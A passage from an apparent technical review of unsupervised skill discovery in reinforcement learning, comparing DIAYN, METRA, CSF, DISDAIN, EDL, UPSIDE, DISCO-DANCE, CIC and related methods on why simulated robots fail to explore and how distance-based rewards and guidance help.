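The entropy weight is also an unlikely explanation, because Park and colleagues' 2022 tests included DIAYN's original value of 0.1. The state may matter more, since the standard ant's 111 numbers include velocities and contact forces but not its x–y position. Longer episodes also give an ant more time to move away from the start and be recognised by where it has gone.

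Training time may also explain the difference. The training curves in *Diversity Is All You Need* cover at most 1 million steps, while Park and colleagues trained for 400 million. The hurdle scores fell between 100 million and 400 million steps, which suggests that skills can lose movement as training continues. The 2018 ants may therefore have been at an earlier stage, though no one in these studies tracked the same ant from walking to posing.

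A poor reimplementation is a less likely explanation for Sharma and colleagues' finding that DIAYN needed the x–y prior, because Sergey Levine co-wrote both the DIAYN and DADS papers and Eysenbach helped reproduce the baselines. But their DADS results fit less well with the 2022 experiment. They plotted the paths across the floor of ants that had learned DADS skills without the x–y prior, and described the skills as having significant control over where the ants went.

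The two DADS experiments may not have been equivalent. Sharma and colleagues used three-dimensional latents drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They also hid the ant's x–y position from the policy and from the model's input, though the model still predicted changes in position. Park and colleagues treat hiding the position as a separate aid and left it out of their plain version of DADS.

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) still describes VIC, DIAYN and DADS as usually preferring static skills, citing the 2022 and 2023 papers among its evidence. The 2018 ants show that this preference isn't universal. DIAYN's objective allows walking but doesn't reward travelling farther, so details such as the state variables and the length of training can determine whether the ant walks. None of these studies changed those details one at a time, so it is unclear which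 of them stopped the ant from walking.

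## The dispute over whether mutual information is at fault

Researchers disagree about why the ants stayed still. Some blame mutual information, because it doesn't measure how far apart states are, and want to replace it. Others reply that the leading distance-based method is still a form of mutual-information training, with one term left out of the policy's reward. Still others argue that no general-purpose measure can identify the useful differences between skills, so people have to supply examples or labels.

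### Measuring dependence by distance

Mutual information is itself a KL divergence:

I(S;Z) = KL(p(s,z) ‖ p(s)p(z)).

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the distribution of states and latents as they occur together and the distribution they would have if the latents were shuffled among the episodes. KL divergence compares the two probabilities at each point and ignores how far apart the points are. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) argues that this lets a network represent only small parts of its data, since any small difference is enough to maximise the KL divergence.

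They proposed comparing the same two distributions by Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose an ant has two skills, one ending 1 centimetre left of the start and the other 1 centimetre right. The mutual information is log 2, or 0.69 nats. To match the shuffled distribution, half of each skill's episodes would have to move 2 centimetres to the other side, so the average move is 1 centimetre. If the skills end 10 metres to either side, the mutual information is still 0.69 nats, but the average move is 10 metres.

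The result depends on how one measures distance. LSD, which got the ant walking in 2022, used the ordinary distance between lists of state variables. The controllability-aware method of Park, Lee and colleagues (CSD) then kept LSD's reward but changed the distance. It trains a model to predict the next state, and counts a step as longer the lower the probability the model assigns to it. Frequent movements become predictable and count for less, which shifts the reward towards changes the agent rarely produces. Both methods still need a compact list of state variables, because in a camera image a moving shadow can change more pixels than an opening drawer.

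### METRA and distance in time

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) uses temporal distance, which is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This distance depends on how the environment works, not on how the state is recorded, so it is the same whether the state is recorded as joint readings or as images.

Their derivation starts from a standard result that turns the Wasserstein distance into a search for a scoring function f(s,z). The function should give high scores to states paired with their own latents and low scores to shuffled pairs, but its value may not change faster than the distance allows. Four simplifications make this practical:

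1. Write the score as an inner product, φ(s)·ψ(z), of two learned vectors.
2. Set ψ(z) to z itself, so that only φ has to be learned.
3. Score only the last state of the episode, as VIC does, and split the result into the changes from one step to the next.
4. Use a prior whose average latent is zero, which makes the term for shuffled pairs vanish.

What remains is a reward for each step:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

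This is LSD's reward. The fourth simplification also explains why LSD needed skill codes that average to zero. Park, Rybkin and Levine show that LSD, CSD and METRA all maximise the same simplified Wasserstein measure and differ only in the distance they use.

For METRA, the rule is that φ may not place two states further apart than their temporal distance. Checking every pair would be impossible, but it is enough to require

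‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

for states one step apart. A route of k steps then moves φ by at most k.

With latents of length 1, this limits the reward for a posture. If an ant can reach a pose in 10 steps, it gets at most 10 over the episode for taking up that pose and nothing for holding it afterwards, unlike in DIAYN. An ant that keeps walking away from the start for 200 steps can get up to 200.

The program trains φ to increase the reward, while a multiplier λ penalises steps longer than a set limit. It raises λ when steps exceed the limit and lowers it when they are under the limit. Soft actor-critic trains the policy on the same reward.

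φ has few dimensions, so it has to leave out most of the state. Park, Rybkin and Levine prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a squared and linear version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Here the variation is in travel time. With two-dimensional latents, φ learned the x–y position of both an ant and a humanoid, even though the humanoid's only input was images.

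### What METRA achieved

Park, Rybkin and Levine tested METRA in five simulated environments, with eight runs in each. The agent received state variables when controlling the ant and the half-cheetah, but only 64 × 64 colour images when controlling a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen. For the four-legged robot and the humanoid, they coloured the floor so that an image showed where the robot was.

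METRA was the only method in the comparison that learned to travel in varied directions from images. LSD learned to travel in varied directions on the ant and half-cheetah, but not when it was trained from images. DIAYN explored little on either the ant, where it had continuous latents, or the half-cheetah, where it had discrete ones. Methods that only seek unfamiliar states also failed to explore the ant's floor fully, because there are always new combinations of joint angles and positions to find.

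The METRA paper presents its comparisons as graphs, but *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers from five runs of its own. Its score is the number of safe 1 × 1 squares visited minus the number of unsafe ones, so the agent must have visited at least as many squares as the score's absolute value. METRA's ant therefore covered at least 1,426 squares on average in one test. DIAYN's ant scored 4.2 or −4.2 depending on the safety rule, which suggests that it never left the four or five squares around its starting point. With image inputs, METRA's four-legged robot covered at least 201 squares and its humanoid at least 22, while DIAYN's scores again had absolute values of about 4.

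Measuring distance in time has drawbacks. A robot may fall off a ledge in five steps and need fifty to climb back, but the distance between two values of φ is the same in both directions, so it can be at most five. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* reports that METRA also often learned clusters of near-duplicate skills, which differed only slightly in direction, and left other directions uncovered. The paper's method builds the environment's symmetry into the networks, so that a skill for walking north also supplies the skills for walking east, south and west. This version covered more of the floor than METRA with both the ant and the four-legged robot.

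### The reply: METRA as mutual-information training

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA's success does not require giving up mutual information. They treat the training of φ and of the policy separately.

They connect φ to contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell pairs that belong together from random pairings. Here each pair consists of a step and the latent that produced it. Writing Δ for φ(s′) − φ(s), and z′ for random latents from the prior, they use the bound

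I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[Δ·z] − E[log E exp(Δ·z′)].

The first term rewards Δ for pointing along the correct latent, and the second penalises it for aligning with random ones. Together they equal the average of the usual skill reward when the discriminator sees two successive states and is proportional to p(z) exp(Δ·z). For latents on a sphere, this discriminator is a von Mises–Fisher distribution whose concentration is the length of Δ, so its confidence can increase as Δ gets longer, as in DISCS.

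METRA trains φ with the same first term but replaces the second term, log E exp(Δ·z′), with a penalty on the squared length of Δ. For short steps the two penalties are nearly the same up to a constant factor, because log E exp(Δ·z′) is close to ‖Δ‖²/(2d) for a latent with d dimensions. Zheng and colleagues tested this on an ant trained by METRA with two-dimensional latents. They measured a slope of 0.231 for log E exp(Δ·z′) against ‖Δ‖², close to the 0.25 that the approximation predicts.

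They also argue that METRA doesn't enforce its distance rule. The program uses a single multiplier for all steps, so in their analysis it limits only the average squared step length. For the trained ant, that average was 0.9884, just under the limit of 1, but some steps exceeded the limit.

METRA's training formula caps the credit for a short step at 0.001, so short steps can hardly make up for long ones. Zheng and colleagues leave the cap out of their analysis because the number is small, but without it short steps can compensate in full. Their analysis therefore doesn't show that METRA's objective permits breaking the rule, although their measurement shows that training broke it. The cap may matter little in practice, since METRA's coverage held up when they varied its size, but they did only two runs per setting.

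### The term missing from the policy's reward

The policy's reward in METRA contains only Δ·z. Zheng and colleagues call the missing second term an "anti-exploration" term, because it penalises long steps in φ. The effect is easy to calculate for a two-dimensional latent of length 1 and a step that points exactly along it:

| Length of Δ | Full mutual-information bound (nats) | Reward without the second term |
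|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 10 |

With the full bound, the reward less than triples when a step's length grows from 1 to 10. Without the second term, the reward grows in proportion to the length. LSD had already dropped the norm term ½‖Δ‖² from continuous DIAYN, and for Gaussian latents the second term is exactly equal to it.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the shortened reward as a lower bound on

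I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;Δ),

which is a form of information bottleneck. Such an objective favours a summary Δ that retains what matters about the latent and little else about the step. They state the bound as an exact inequality, but their proof relies on approximations, including the one for short steps.

They then built a simpler method on this account, contrastive successor features (CSF). CSF trains φ directly on the contrastive bound, so it needs no multiplier, and it gives the policy the same reward as METRA. The learning algorithm predicts the total future change in φ as a vector, rather than the total future reward as a single number. The inner product of this vector with z gives the value of an action. CSF removes three of METRA's settings and adds one, a weight on the second term when training φ.

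The main comparison covered METRA's five environments plus a robot arm that pushes objects, with ten runs of each method. CSF matched the best earlier results for coverage on four of the six. It did much better than METRA on the robot arm and worse on the four-legged robot. In a second test, each agent had to reach goals without further training and was scored on the share of time it stayed at the goal. CSF did better than METRA on the ant but somewhat worse on the four-legged robot, the humanoid and the kitchen. When a higher-level controller chose the skills, CSF and METRA performed about equally on most tasks, and CSF beat every other method.

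The word "comparable" is therefore fair, though matching the results took tuning. Zheng and colleagues found that both methods were sensitive to the number of latent dimensions, especially CSF, for which they used between two and nine depending on the environment. Neither method worked reliably in a maze game with discrete actions, a limited view and a layout that changed between episodes.

### How much of the objection survives

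The ablation experiments in *Can a MISL Fly?* support a narrower claim than its title suggests. Replacing METRA's training of φ with the contrastive bound left the ant's coverage unchanged, so a Wasserstein distance is not necessary for that step. But when Zheng and colleagues restored the term that CSF leaves out of the policy's reward, CSF failed to discover skills. They acknowledge that maximising the mutual-information bound alone did not work.

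CSF's score is the inner product of z with a change in φ. Replacing it with any of three alternatives, including a general network that took both states as input, made coverage collapse. A weight of 1 on the second term gives the ordinary bound for training φ, but coverage was worse at weights of 1 or below than at 2, 5 and 10.

The inner product matters because, as with LSD, a leg that swings out and back gets zero total reward. Mutual information between latents and steps lacks this property, and it can be as high for an ant that shifts by a millimetre as for one that walks. In CSF, the incentive to travel comes from the inner product, the limit on step length and the missing term. Zheng and colleagues have shown that mutual information can train φ, but this doesn't answer the complaint that it doesn't make the policy travel.

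The contrastive loss isn't enough to produce travel either. CIC, an earlier method, scores steps against latents with a contrastive loss and adds a bonus for states unlike those already seen. In the METRA experiments, CIC still left large parts of the environments unexplored. CIC also differs from CSF in its score and its latents, so this result doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Reference motions

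Both sides of this argument judge skills mainly by how far they move the agent, which is a poor measure for a humanoid that should punch, sidestep or walk backwards. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained METRA on a simulated human body with 69 action dimensions, and the body's arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and without any recognisable pattern.

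RGSD starts from 20 recorded human motions. Before the agent acts, contrastive learning maps each recording's states close to a single direction on a sphere and separates the directions of different recordings. RGSD then trains the policy with DIAYN's reward. When the latent is a recording's direction, the reward is highest in that recording's states, so the policy learns to imitate that motion. When the latent is a random direction, the policy explores new behaviour. Every episode starts from a state in one of the recordings.

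Rho, Trinh and colleagues measured realism by comparing the statistics of generated and recorded motions, with lower scores meaning a closer match. For running, DIAYN scored 132.0, METRA 140.3 and RGSD 9.4. To make the comparison fairer to the unguided methods, they tried 500 latents and kept the one closest to the recording. Because only RGSD was given the recordings, the result shows that unguided training is unlikely to produce human running by itself, but not that RGSD is better at finding skills in general.

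RGSD did produce motions that were not in its examples. From one recording of a sidestep to the right, it learned sidesteps with various degrees of turning. In a goal-reaching test, it kept to a sidestepping or backward style even when it had to take a large detour, while three imitation-based methods often abandoned the style.

Rho, Trinh and colleagues, who used DIAYN as their base, tried METRA's reward and found that it fails on repetitive motions. Their states describe the body relative to itself, so after a full stride the humanoid is back in nearly the same state. The total change in φ is then close to zero, and so is METRA's reward. When they added the position on the floor or a clock to the state, φ mainly tracked those additions and captured little of the movement. DIAYN's reward avoids this problem because it scores each state separately. A mutual-information reward can therefore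 produce useful skills if something else has first determined what the latents mean. Rho, Kim and colleagues made the same point about their game-playing robots.

### Labels from a teacher

COLLIE keeps METRA's reward and adds human judgement about which states are desirable. A teacher labels short stretches of behaviour as good, neutral or bad. For every other state, the program finds the nearest labelled example of each kind, measured in φ, and calculates a weight w(s) between 0 and 2. The reward becomes

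r = w(s) (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z,

so movement counts for more in desirable regions. Because φ keeps states close together if they are a few steps apart, one label can inform the weights of many neighbouring states.

Luan and colleagues used 40 labelled stretches of 20 steps in most tests and 100 labels in the tests from images. A program that knew the rules of each task supplied them in place of a person. The scores are safe squares minus unsafe ones:

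| Task | DIAYN | LSD | METRA | COLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, go north | −4.2 | −1,056.8 | −1,425.8 | 1,333.2 |
| Ant, stay within a range | 4.2 | −916.8 | −1,247.4 | 362.2 |
| Ant, avoid holes | 4.2 | 933.2 | 1,179.0 | 1,149.2 |
| Half-cheetah, don't flip | 8.8 | 71.2 | 187.2 | 215.6 |
| Four-legged robot from images, go north | −4.2 | −0.6 | −200.8 | 128.4 |
| Humanoid from images, avoid holes | 3.6 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 80.6 |

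METRA travels furthest into forbidden areas because its reward doesn't distinguish them from permitted ones. DIAYN avoids most penalties by staying put. When Luan and colleagues scored every skill on a task that penalised leaving a permitted range, DIAYN averaged 210 and COLLIE averaged −913, although they write that COLLIE had the highest average on every task. COLLIE's best skill scored 674, while DIAYN's best scored 245. On this task, COLLIE's set is therefore preferable only if the user can choose a skill rather than having to accept a random one.

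COLLIE tolerated some wrong labels. Random labels near the boundary lowered its score on the first task from 1,333 to 1,084. With only 10 labels it averaged 801, but results varied widely between runs.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask the teacher to name the kind of behaviour, such as running or flipping, or to mark it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. Their method, SRSD, reserves part of the latent for a code for one category and rewards the policy when the network predicts that category. SRSD adds this reward to a contrastive skill reward and an exploration bonus like CIC's. Since each category has its own code, the policy can't satisfy the category reward by performing the easiest category under every latent.

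The experiments compared SRSD with CIC, LSD and other methods on four simulated robots, but not with DIAYN. After a short period of training on each task, SRSD was more likely than not to outperform each of the other methods. The teacher was again a program, which supplied up to 1,400 labels. It based its categories on the rewards of the test tasks, so SRSD had information about them in advance. The comparison with CIC and LSD therefore measures how much that information helps, not how well SRSD would do on tasks nobody had anticipated.

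When the program randomly chose stretches to label, only 15 per cent of the four-legged robot's labels and 2 per cent of the hopper's fell into any relevant category. Choosing stretches that the network already classified as relevant raised the share above half for every robot. In a small test of human labelling, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes for a point moving in a circular room. The resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels, though the human and simulated labels disagreed 30 per cent of the time.

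### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies varies the measure, the missing term and the outside information separately. COLLIE comes closest, by changing the distance while keeping the labels the same. Replacing temporal distance with ordinary distance between state variables cut the score from 1,333 to 658 on the ant's northward task and from 216 to 104 on the half-cheetah. But both versions left out the anti-exploration term, so the comparison doesn't test mutual information.

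A cleaner test would train one robot with the same φ, latents and learning algorithm, and vary only the policy's reward. Each run would use one of three rewards: the full mutual-information bound, the bound plus a bonus for unfamiliar states, or METRA's shortened reward. If mutual information only lacks an incentive to explore, the bonus should make the robot travel about as far as METRA's reward does. If distance is essential, the robot with the bonus should stay near its starting point and keep finding new combinations of joint angles there.

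The test also needs behaviours that don't involve travel. A humanoid could be trained with no outside information, with recordings of some motions, or with labels for some categories, then tested on tasks that require other motions, such as punching or turning on the spot. Recordings and labels should help with motions similar to those they cover. If METRA or CSF, given enough latents but no outside information, matched training with recordings or labels on the remaining motions, a general-purpose measure would be sufficient. If they again produced only travel or disordered movement, someone would have to specify which differences matter, whichever measure the reward used.

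## Why skills stay in familiar states

A discriminator learns only from states that the policy has already visited. This encourages the policy to stay near its starting point, separately from the anti-exploration term that Zheng and colleagues identified. The x–y prior, which limits the discriminator's input to a robot's position on the floor, doesn't remove this problem.

### The reward for entering a new state

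Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, worked out the reward for N equally likely skills and a discriminator that fits its data perfectly. A state that only one skill visits gives the maximum reward, log N. The discriminator has no data on a state that no skill has visited, and Campos and colleagues assume that it assigns 1/N to every skill there. The reward is then log(1/N) + log N, or zero. They get the same two values for methods such as DADS, which predict states from latents.

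In the four-room gridworld where Strouse and colleagues trained 128 skills, a skill that shares its final square with three others gets a reward of log(128/4), or 3.47 nats. If it ended in an empty square instead, its reward would start at about zero and rise to log 128, or 4.85 nats, after enough visits for the discriminator to recognise the skill there. But the low initial reward makes the policy less likely to return, so those visits may never happen.

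Adding more skills doesn't solve this. In *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) added skills to DIAYN during training, and most of the new skills stayed near the start, among the existing ones. The discriminator became less accurate, and the agent covered no more of the state space.

Strouse and colleagues point out that the skill reward does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty in the discriminator's predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when several skills visit the same state, and the policy has to change to reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the discriminator has had too little training data from a state, and the policy only has to keep visiting that state to reduce it.

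### Gaussian discriminators and extrapolation

The argument carries over to continuous latents if a factored Gaussian discriminator falls back on the prior in new states. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each coordinate, the reward is

Σ [zᵢ²/2 − zᵢ²/2 − log 1] = 0

for every latent. A familiar state that reveals two coordinates to within 0.1 pays about 4.6 nats on average, so leaving it for a new state costs the policy that much.

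Nothing in a neural network makes its predictions return to the prior where it lacks data. Suppose an ant has a one-dimensional latent and has never gone more than 1 metre from its start. Within that range, the network has learned to predict the latent with a mean equal to the ant's position in metres and a standard deviation of 0.1. For a latent of 1.5, the reward at 1 metre is −9.1. If the same pattern continues beyond 1 metre, the reward at 1.5 metres is 3.4, which encourages the ant to go farther than it has before. If the predicted mean instead drops to 0 there while the standard deviation stays at 0.1, the reward is −109, far below the zero that a return to the prior would give.

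Discrete discriminators also extrapolate. Campos and colleagues mapped a trained discriminator's predictions over a maze and found that it extended each skill's region into rooms the agent had never entered. The skills could have gone there without losing reward, but they already earned nearly log N where they were, so they had little to gain by moving. Pessimism about new states is therefore sufficient to keep an agent in familiar ones, but not necessary. When they used a Gaussian model of the states given the latent, the highest reward for some skills was in unexplored areas, yet the agent still seldom left the first room.

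### DISDAIN

Strouse and colleagues proposed paying the policy for the discriminator's lack of data. Their method, DISDAIN (discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward), trains several discriminators that start from different random weights. The members should come to agree in states that the agent visits often, but they may disagree in new ones. With M members q₁ to q_M, the bonus is

H[(1/M) Σ qⱼ(z|s)] − (1/M) Σ H[qⱼ(z|s)],

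the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. It estimates how much the members would learn from being told which skill was running.

The table works this out for two skills and two members. Each prediction is the probability of skill 1.

| State | Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Bonus (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
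| Familiar, both skills visit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Familiar, mostly skill 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The average prediction in the new state is 0.5, so its skill reward is zero, just as it is where the two skills overlap. These states differ only in their bonus. Skill 1 earns log 0.9 + log 2 = 0.588 in the state that the other skill rarely visits, so the bonus needs a weight above 1.6 to make the new state more rewarding. Strouse and colleagues used weights of 10 in the gridworld and 180 on Atari games.

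The bonus depends on the members making different mistakes. If both returned 0.5 in a new state, as they do in the simple account of pessimism, the bonus would be zero there too.

In the gridworld, two discriminators and the DISDAIN bonus roughly tripled the number of effective skills, from under 30. The best runs reached about 90 of a possible 103. Two discriminators without the bonus helped only slightly. A simpler bonus, for reaching squares where few episodes had ended, worked about as well as DISDAIN. These results come from the best 10 of 20 runs for each method, and both bonuses made learning slower and more variable.

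Counting visits is impractical for Atari games, which have too many possible screens. Strouse and colleagues compared DISDAIN there with random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for screens on which one network fails to predict the output of another, randomly weighted network. Each method had 64 latents, three runs per game, and 20 steps per skill. The table counts the games, out of 57, in which each method learned more skills than training without a bonus:

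| Method | Any gain | More than 5 extra skills | More than 10 extra skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN, 40 discriminators | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| 40 discriminators, no bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| RND | 28 | 2 | 1 |

DISDAIN's advantage was consistent but usually small, at most five extra skills in most games. Its agents also visited more places over training as a whole. But coverage within single episodes clearly improved in only two of the six games where Strouse and colleagues could measure it. One of the two was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a well-known test of exploration.

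All these tests used discrete skills. With continuous latents, the average of several Gaussians is a mixture whose entropy has no exact formula, so a program would have to approximate the first term of the bonus.

### Exploring first and assigning skills afterwards

Campos and colleagues removed the problem by separating exploration from skill learning. Their method, EDL (Explore, Discover and Learn), has three stages:

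1. Collect states from all over the environment.
2. Train a variational autoencoder on those states to compress each one into one of N codes. The codes become the latents, and the decoder q(s|z) gives the states that belong to each code.
3. Train the policy with the reward log q(s|z), which is highest in the states that belong to its latent.

The decoder doesn't change during the third stage, so the reward for a distant state no longer depends on whether the policy has been there. The same autoencoder can also work for several starting positions. When Campos and colleagues moved the start from the middle of a corridor to its left end, EDL learned nearly the same skills, while the usual methods learned completely different ones.

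They tested EDL in two-dimensional mazes with ten skills. In a maze of rooms joined by narrow gaps, the usual methods reached no further than a policy with random weights, while EDL's skills spread through the whole maze. For EDL's first stage, they had tried State Marginal Matching (SMM), which rewards an agent for visiting states it has rarely seen. SMM worked in a simpler maze but failed in this one, so they gave EDL states sampled evenly from the entire maze instead. The result shows that EDL can turn good coverage into skills, but it doesn't solve the exploration problem.

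Even when EDL had identified where a skill should go, the policy didn't always get there. EDL's Gaussian decoder measures straight-line distance, ignoring walls, so a policy could get stuck on the near side of one. Campos and colleagues needed an additional technique to escape such dead ends.

### Trees of skills

UPSIDE, the method Kamienny and colleagues proposed for varying the number of skills, also lets new skills start where old ones end. Each skill has a directed part, which heads for some region, followed by a diffusing part, which moves at random. In the maze tests, each part lasted 10 steps. The discriminator scores only the diffusing part. If the directed parts of two skills end close together, their diffusing parts overlap, so the reward pushes the skills apart. DIAYN's action-entropy term has a similar purpose, but it spreads the randomness over the whole episode.

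Once the discriminator recognises a group of skills well enough, UPSIDE attaches new skills to their endpoints and repeats the process. This builds a tree in which each branch reaches further from the start. The earlier skills in the tree take the agent through familiar states, so a new skill doesn't have to cross them before it can reach states that distinguish it from other skills.

Kamienny and colleagues made the maze with narrow gaps five times as wide and divided it into 100 squares. The table gives the average number of squares reached:

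| Method | Squares reached |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 29.2 |
| DIAYN, 10 skills | 17.7 |
| DIAYN, 50 skills | 30.0 |
| DIAYN skills in a tree | 38.3 |
| EDL, 50 skills, given states from the whole maze | 33.3 |
| UPSIDE without the tree, 50 skills | 51.3 |
| UPSIDE | 85.7 |

DIAYN with 50 skills did no better than random actions. UPSIDE's random part and its tree each helped alone, but using both worked much better. EDL's low score suggests that reaching a distant goal in a maze this large is hard even when the goal is already known. On the ant, DIAYN learned 20 recognisable skills using a discriminator that received only x–y position, but the ant took a few steps and then hovered near the start, while UPSIDE's skills moved it further.

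UPSIDE's tree of skills is awkward to use after training, because a skill far from the root can run only after all the skills that lead to it. When Kim and colleagues trained an ant in a Π-shaped maze and then fine-tuned its best skill to reach the farthest region, UPSIDE failed in all 20 runs. Its usual fine-tuning procedure adjusts only the last skill in a chain, so any detours made by the earlier skills remain.

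### Guidance from the skill nearest the frontier

Kim and colleagues also criticise DISDAIN's bonus for running out. The first skill to reach a new room produces data there, the discriminators' predictions come to agree, and the bonus disappears before the other skills arrive. Bonuses for rarely visited states last longer but don't indicate which way to go.

DISCO-DANCE, a method by Kim and colleagues, uses one skill to lead others. At intervals, the program runs every skill to its end, takes some random steps, and finds which of the resulting states lies in the emptiest region. The skill that led there becomes the guide. This may not be the skill that travelled farthest, since that one may have ended in a corner. When the researchers chose the most distant skill instead, coverage in their maze with narrow gaps fell from 86 squares to 70.

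Skills that the discriminator recognises with probability below ½ become apprentices. Each gets the usual skill reward minus a penalty proportional to

(1 − q(z|s)) × KL(π(a|s,z) ‖ π(a|s,z*)),

where z* is the guide's latent. The penalty makes an apprentice act like the guide, which carries it through states where its skill reward is low. Once the discriminator recognises the apprentice, the penalty stops and the skill reward can separate it from the guide.

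Kim and colleagues tested the method in several mazes, again counting squares out of 100 and averaging over ten runs:

| Method | Point, narrow gaps | Ant, no obstacles | Ant, U-shaped maze | Ant, Π-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 52.4 | 72.7 | 46.8 | 22.5 |
| DISDAIN | 61.7 | 70.1 | 45.8 | 22.9 |
| SMM | 54.8 | 99.5 | 58.9 | 25.4 |
| APS | 61.9 | 83.1 | 59.6 | 26.3 |
| UPSIDE | 78.9 | 74.5 | 63.6 | 29.9 |
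| DISCO-DANCE | 86.3 | 98.9 | 68.3 | 39.0 |

The Π-shaped maze gives the clearest support for guidance. When the maze has narrow gaps, DISCO-DANCE's lead over UPSIDE is small compared with the variation between runs. DISDAIN made no difference in the ant experiment, but Kim and colleagues used their own implementation and trained it for 5 million steps, whereas by their account the original gridworld experiment used billions.

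Changing the skill reward helped about as much as adding guidance. In the Π-shaped maze, LSD reached 38.8 squares without a guide and 45.8 with one, so the two remedies seem to address partly different problems.

### Contrastive Intrinsic Control and the benchmark

When the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark came out in 2021, skill-based methods, including DIAYN, did substantially worse on it than methods that reward prediction errors or visiting varied states.

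*Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (Laskin, 2022) attributes this to the discriminator's need for data. It argues that classifying or predicting latents accurately takes exponentially many varied examples, which is manageable only when few behaviours are possible. If a latent has ten coordinates, each with four distinguishable levels, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. At one latent per 1,000-step episode, the benchmark's 2 million practice steps cover only 2,000 of them. The argument is weaker for a factored Gaussian if each coordinate controls its own feature of the behaviour, because the discriminator can then learn each coordinate without seeing every combination.

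As evidence, Laskin compares two versions of the hopper. In one, the episode ends when the robot loses its balance, which he says leaves it fewer possible behaviours. In the other, every episode lasts 1,000 steps. DIAYN scored well on the hopping task in the first version and near zero in the second. So did an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step, and it scored higher than DIAYN in the first version. That agent has no discriminator, so a shortage of data can't explain its failure in the second version. A likelier reason for both agents' scores is that the hopper learns to stay upright from any positive reward per step when falling ends the episode.

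*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the discriminator with a contrastive network that turns each step (s, s′) into a vector h. Training pushes h to match the latent active at that step more closely than the vectors of other steps do. The policy's reward is roughly the average of log ‖h − h′‖ over the nearest neighbours h′ among past steps, so it is high for unfamiliar behaviour.

CIC's average score over the middle half of its runs was 79 per cent higher than that of APS, the next-best skill-based method, and 18 per cent higher than that of ProtoRL, previously the best method of any kind. Each method had ten runs on each task.

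Although CIC performed best with 64-dimensional latents, its reward doesn't depend on the latent, so it doesn't directly reward the policy for making its skills distinct. Laskin and colleagues tried adding terms that depend on how well steps match latents. A discriminator term lowered the average score on eight tasks from 0.78 to 0.62. A bonus for the discriminator's uncertainty, an idea they credit to Strouse and colleagues, gave 0.77. The choice of latent still affected how well the robot did a task, so the policy hadn't ignored the latent. But CIC's success is better evidence that exploring widely helps than that making skills recognisable does.

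### Comparisons in 2026

Skill-based methods no longer trail on this benchmark, where DiMS came first overall in its 2026 tests.

Kim and colleagues found earlier that exploration bonuses don't always help. On eight tasks with a half-cheetah and a four-legged robot, DIAYN scored 553 on average, while DISDAIN, SMM and APS, which add such bonuses, averaged between 521 and 532. DISCO-DANCE averaged 655, and training without practice beforehand averaged 422. Kim and colleagues suggest that 2 million steps were too few for the bonuses to help.

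The more recent *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* introduces GenDa, a method that builds on METRA. GenDa had higher coverage than DIAYN, CIC, METRA and CSF in every environment, including a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions and a fish, for which none of the other methods learned meaningful skills.

GenDa addresses a different obstacle from discriminator pessimism. Methods such as METRA store each episode with the latent that produced it and reuse it many times. But φ changes during training, so an episode recorded under "go north" may now fit the latent for "go east". GenDa relabels each stored episode with the direction from φ(s₀) to φ(s_T), using a recent version of φ. It also removes information that φ already captures, such as position on the floor, from the policy's input so that a skill works the same way everywhere.

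The table shows how often a higher-level controller using each method's skills reached a random goal, averaged over four runs. The test did not include DIAYN or CIC.

| Robot and starting point | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, same start as in practice | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Four-legged robot, same start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
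| Four-legged robot, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, same start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Dog, random start | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Fish, same start | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

METRA's skills worked well for the four-legged robot from the usual starting point but almost never from a random one. A version of GenDa without the input filter had the same weakness, although it covered a large area during training. An agent can therefore explore widely and still learn skills that depend on where it started.

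## Skill rewards added to a task reward

An agent that already has a task can receive the skill reward as a bonus, in the hope that it will learn several ways of doing the task instead of one. Training then maximises

E[R] + β I(S;Z),

where R is the return, the total task reward over an episode, and β is the weight on the bonus. In practice the program pays β × (log q(z|s) − log p(z)) on top of the task reward at each step.

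The task reward doesn't depend on the latent, so the same behaviour maximises it for every latent. The added skill reward encourages any difference in behaviour the discriminator can detect, whether or not it matters to the task.

### A choice between two doors

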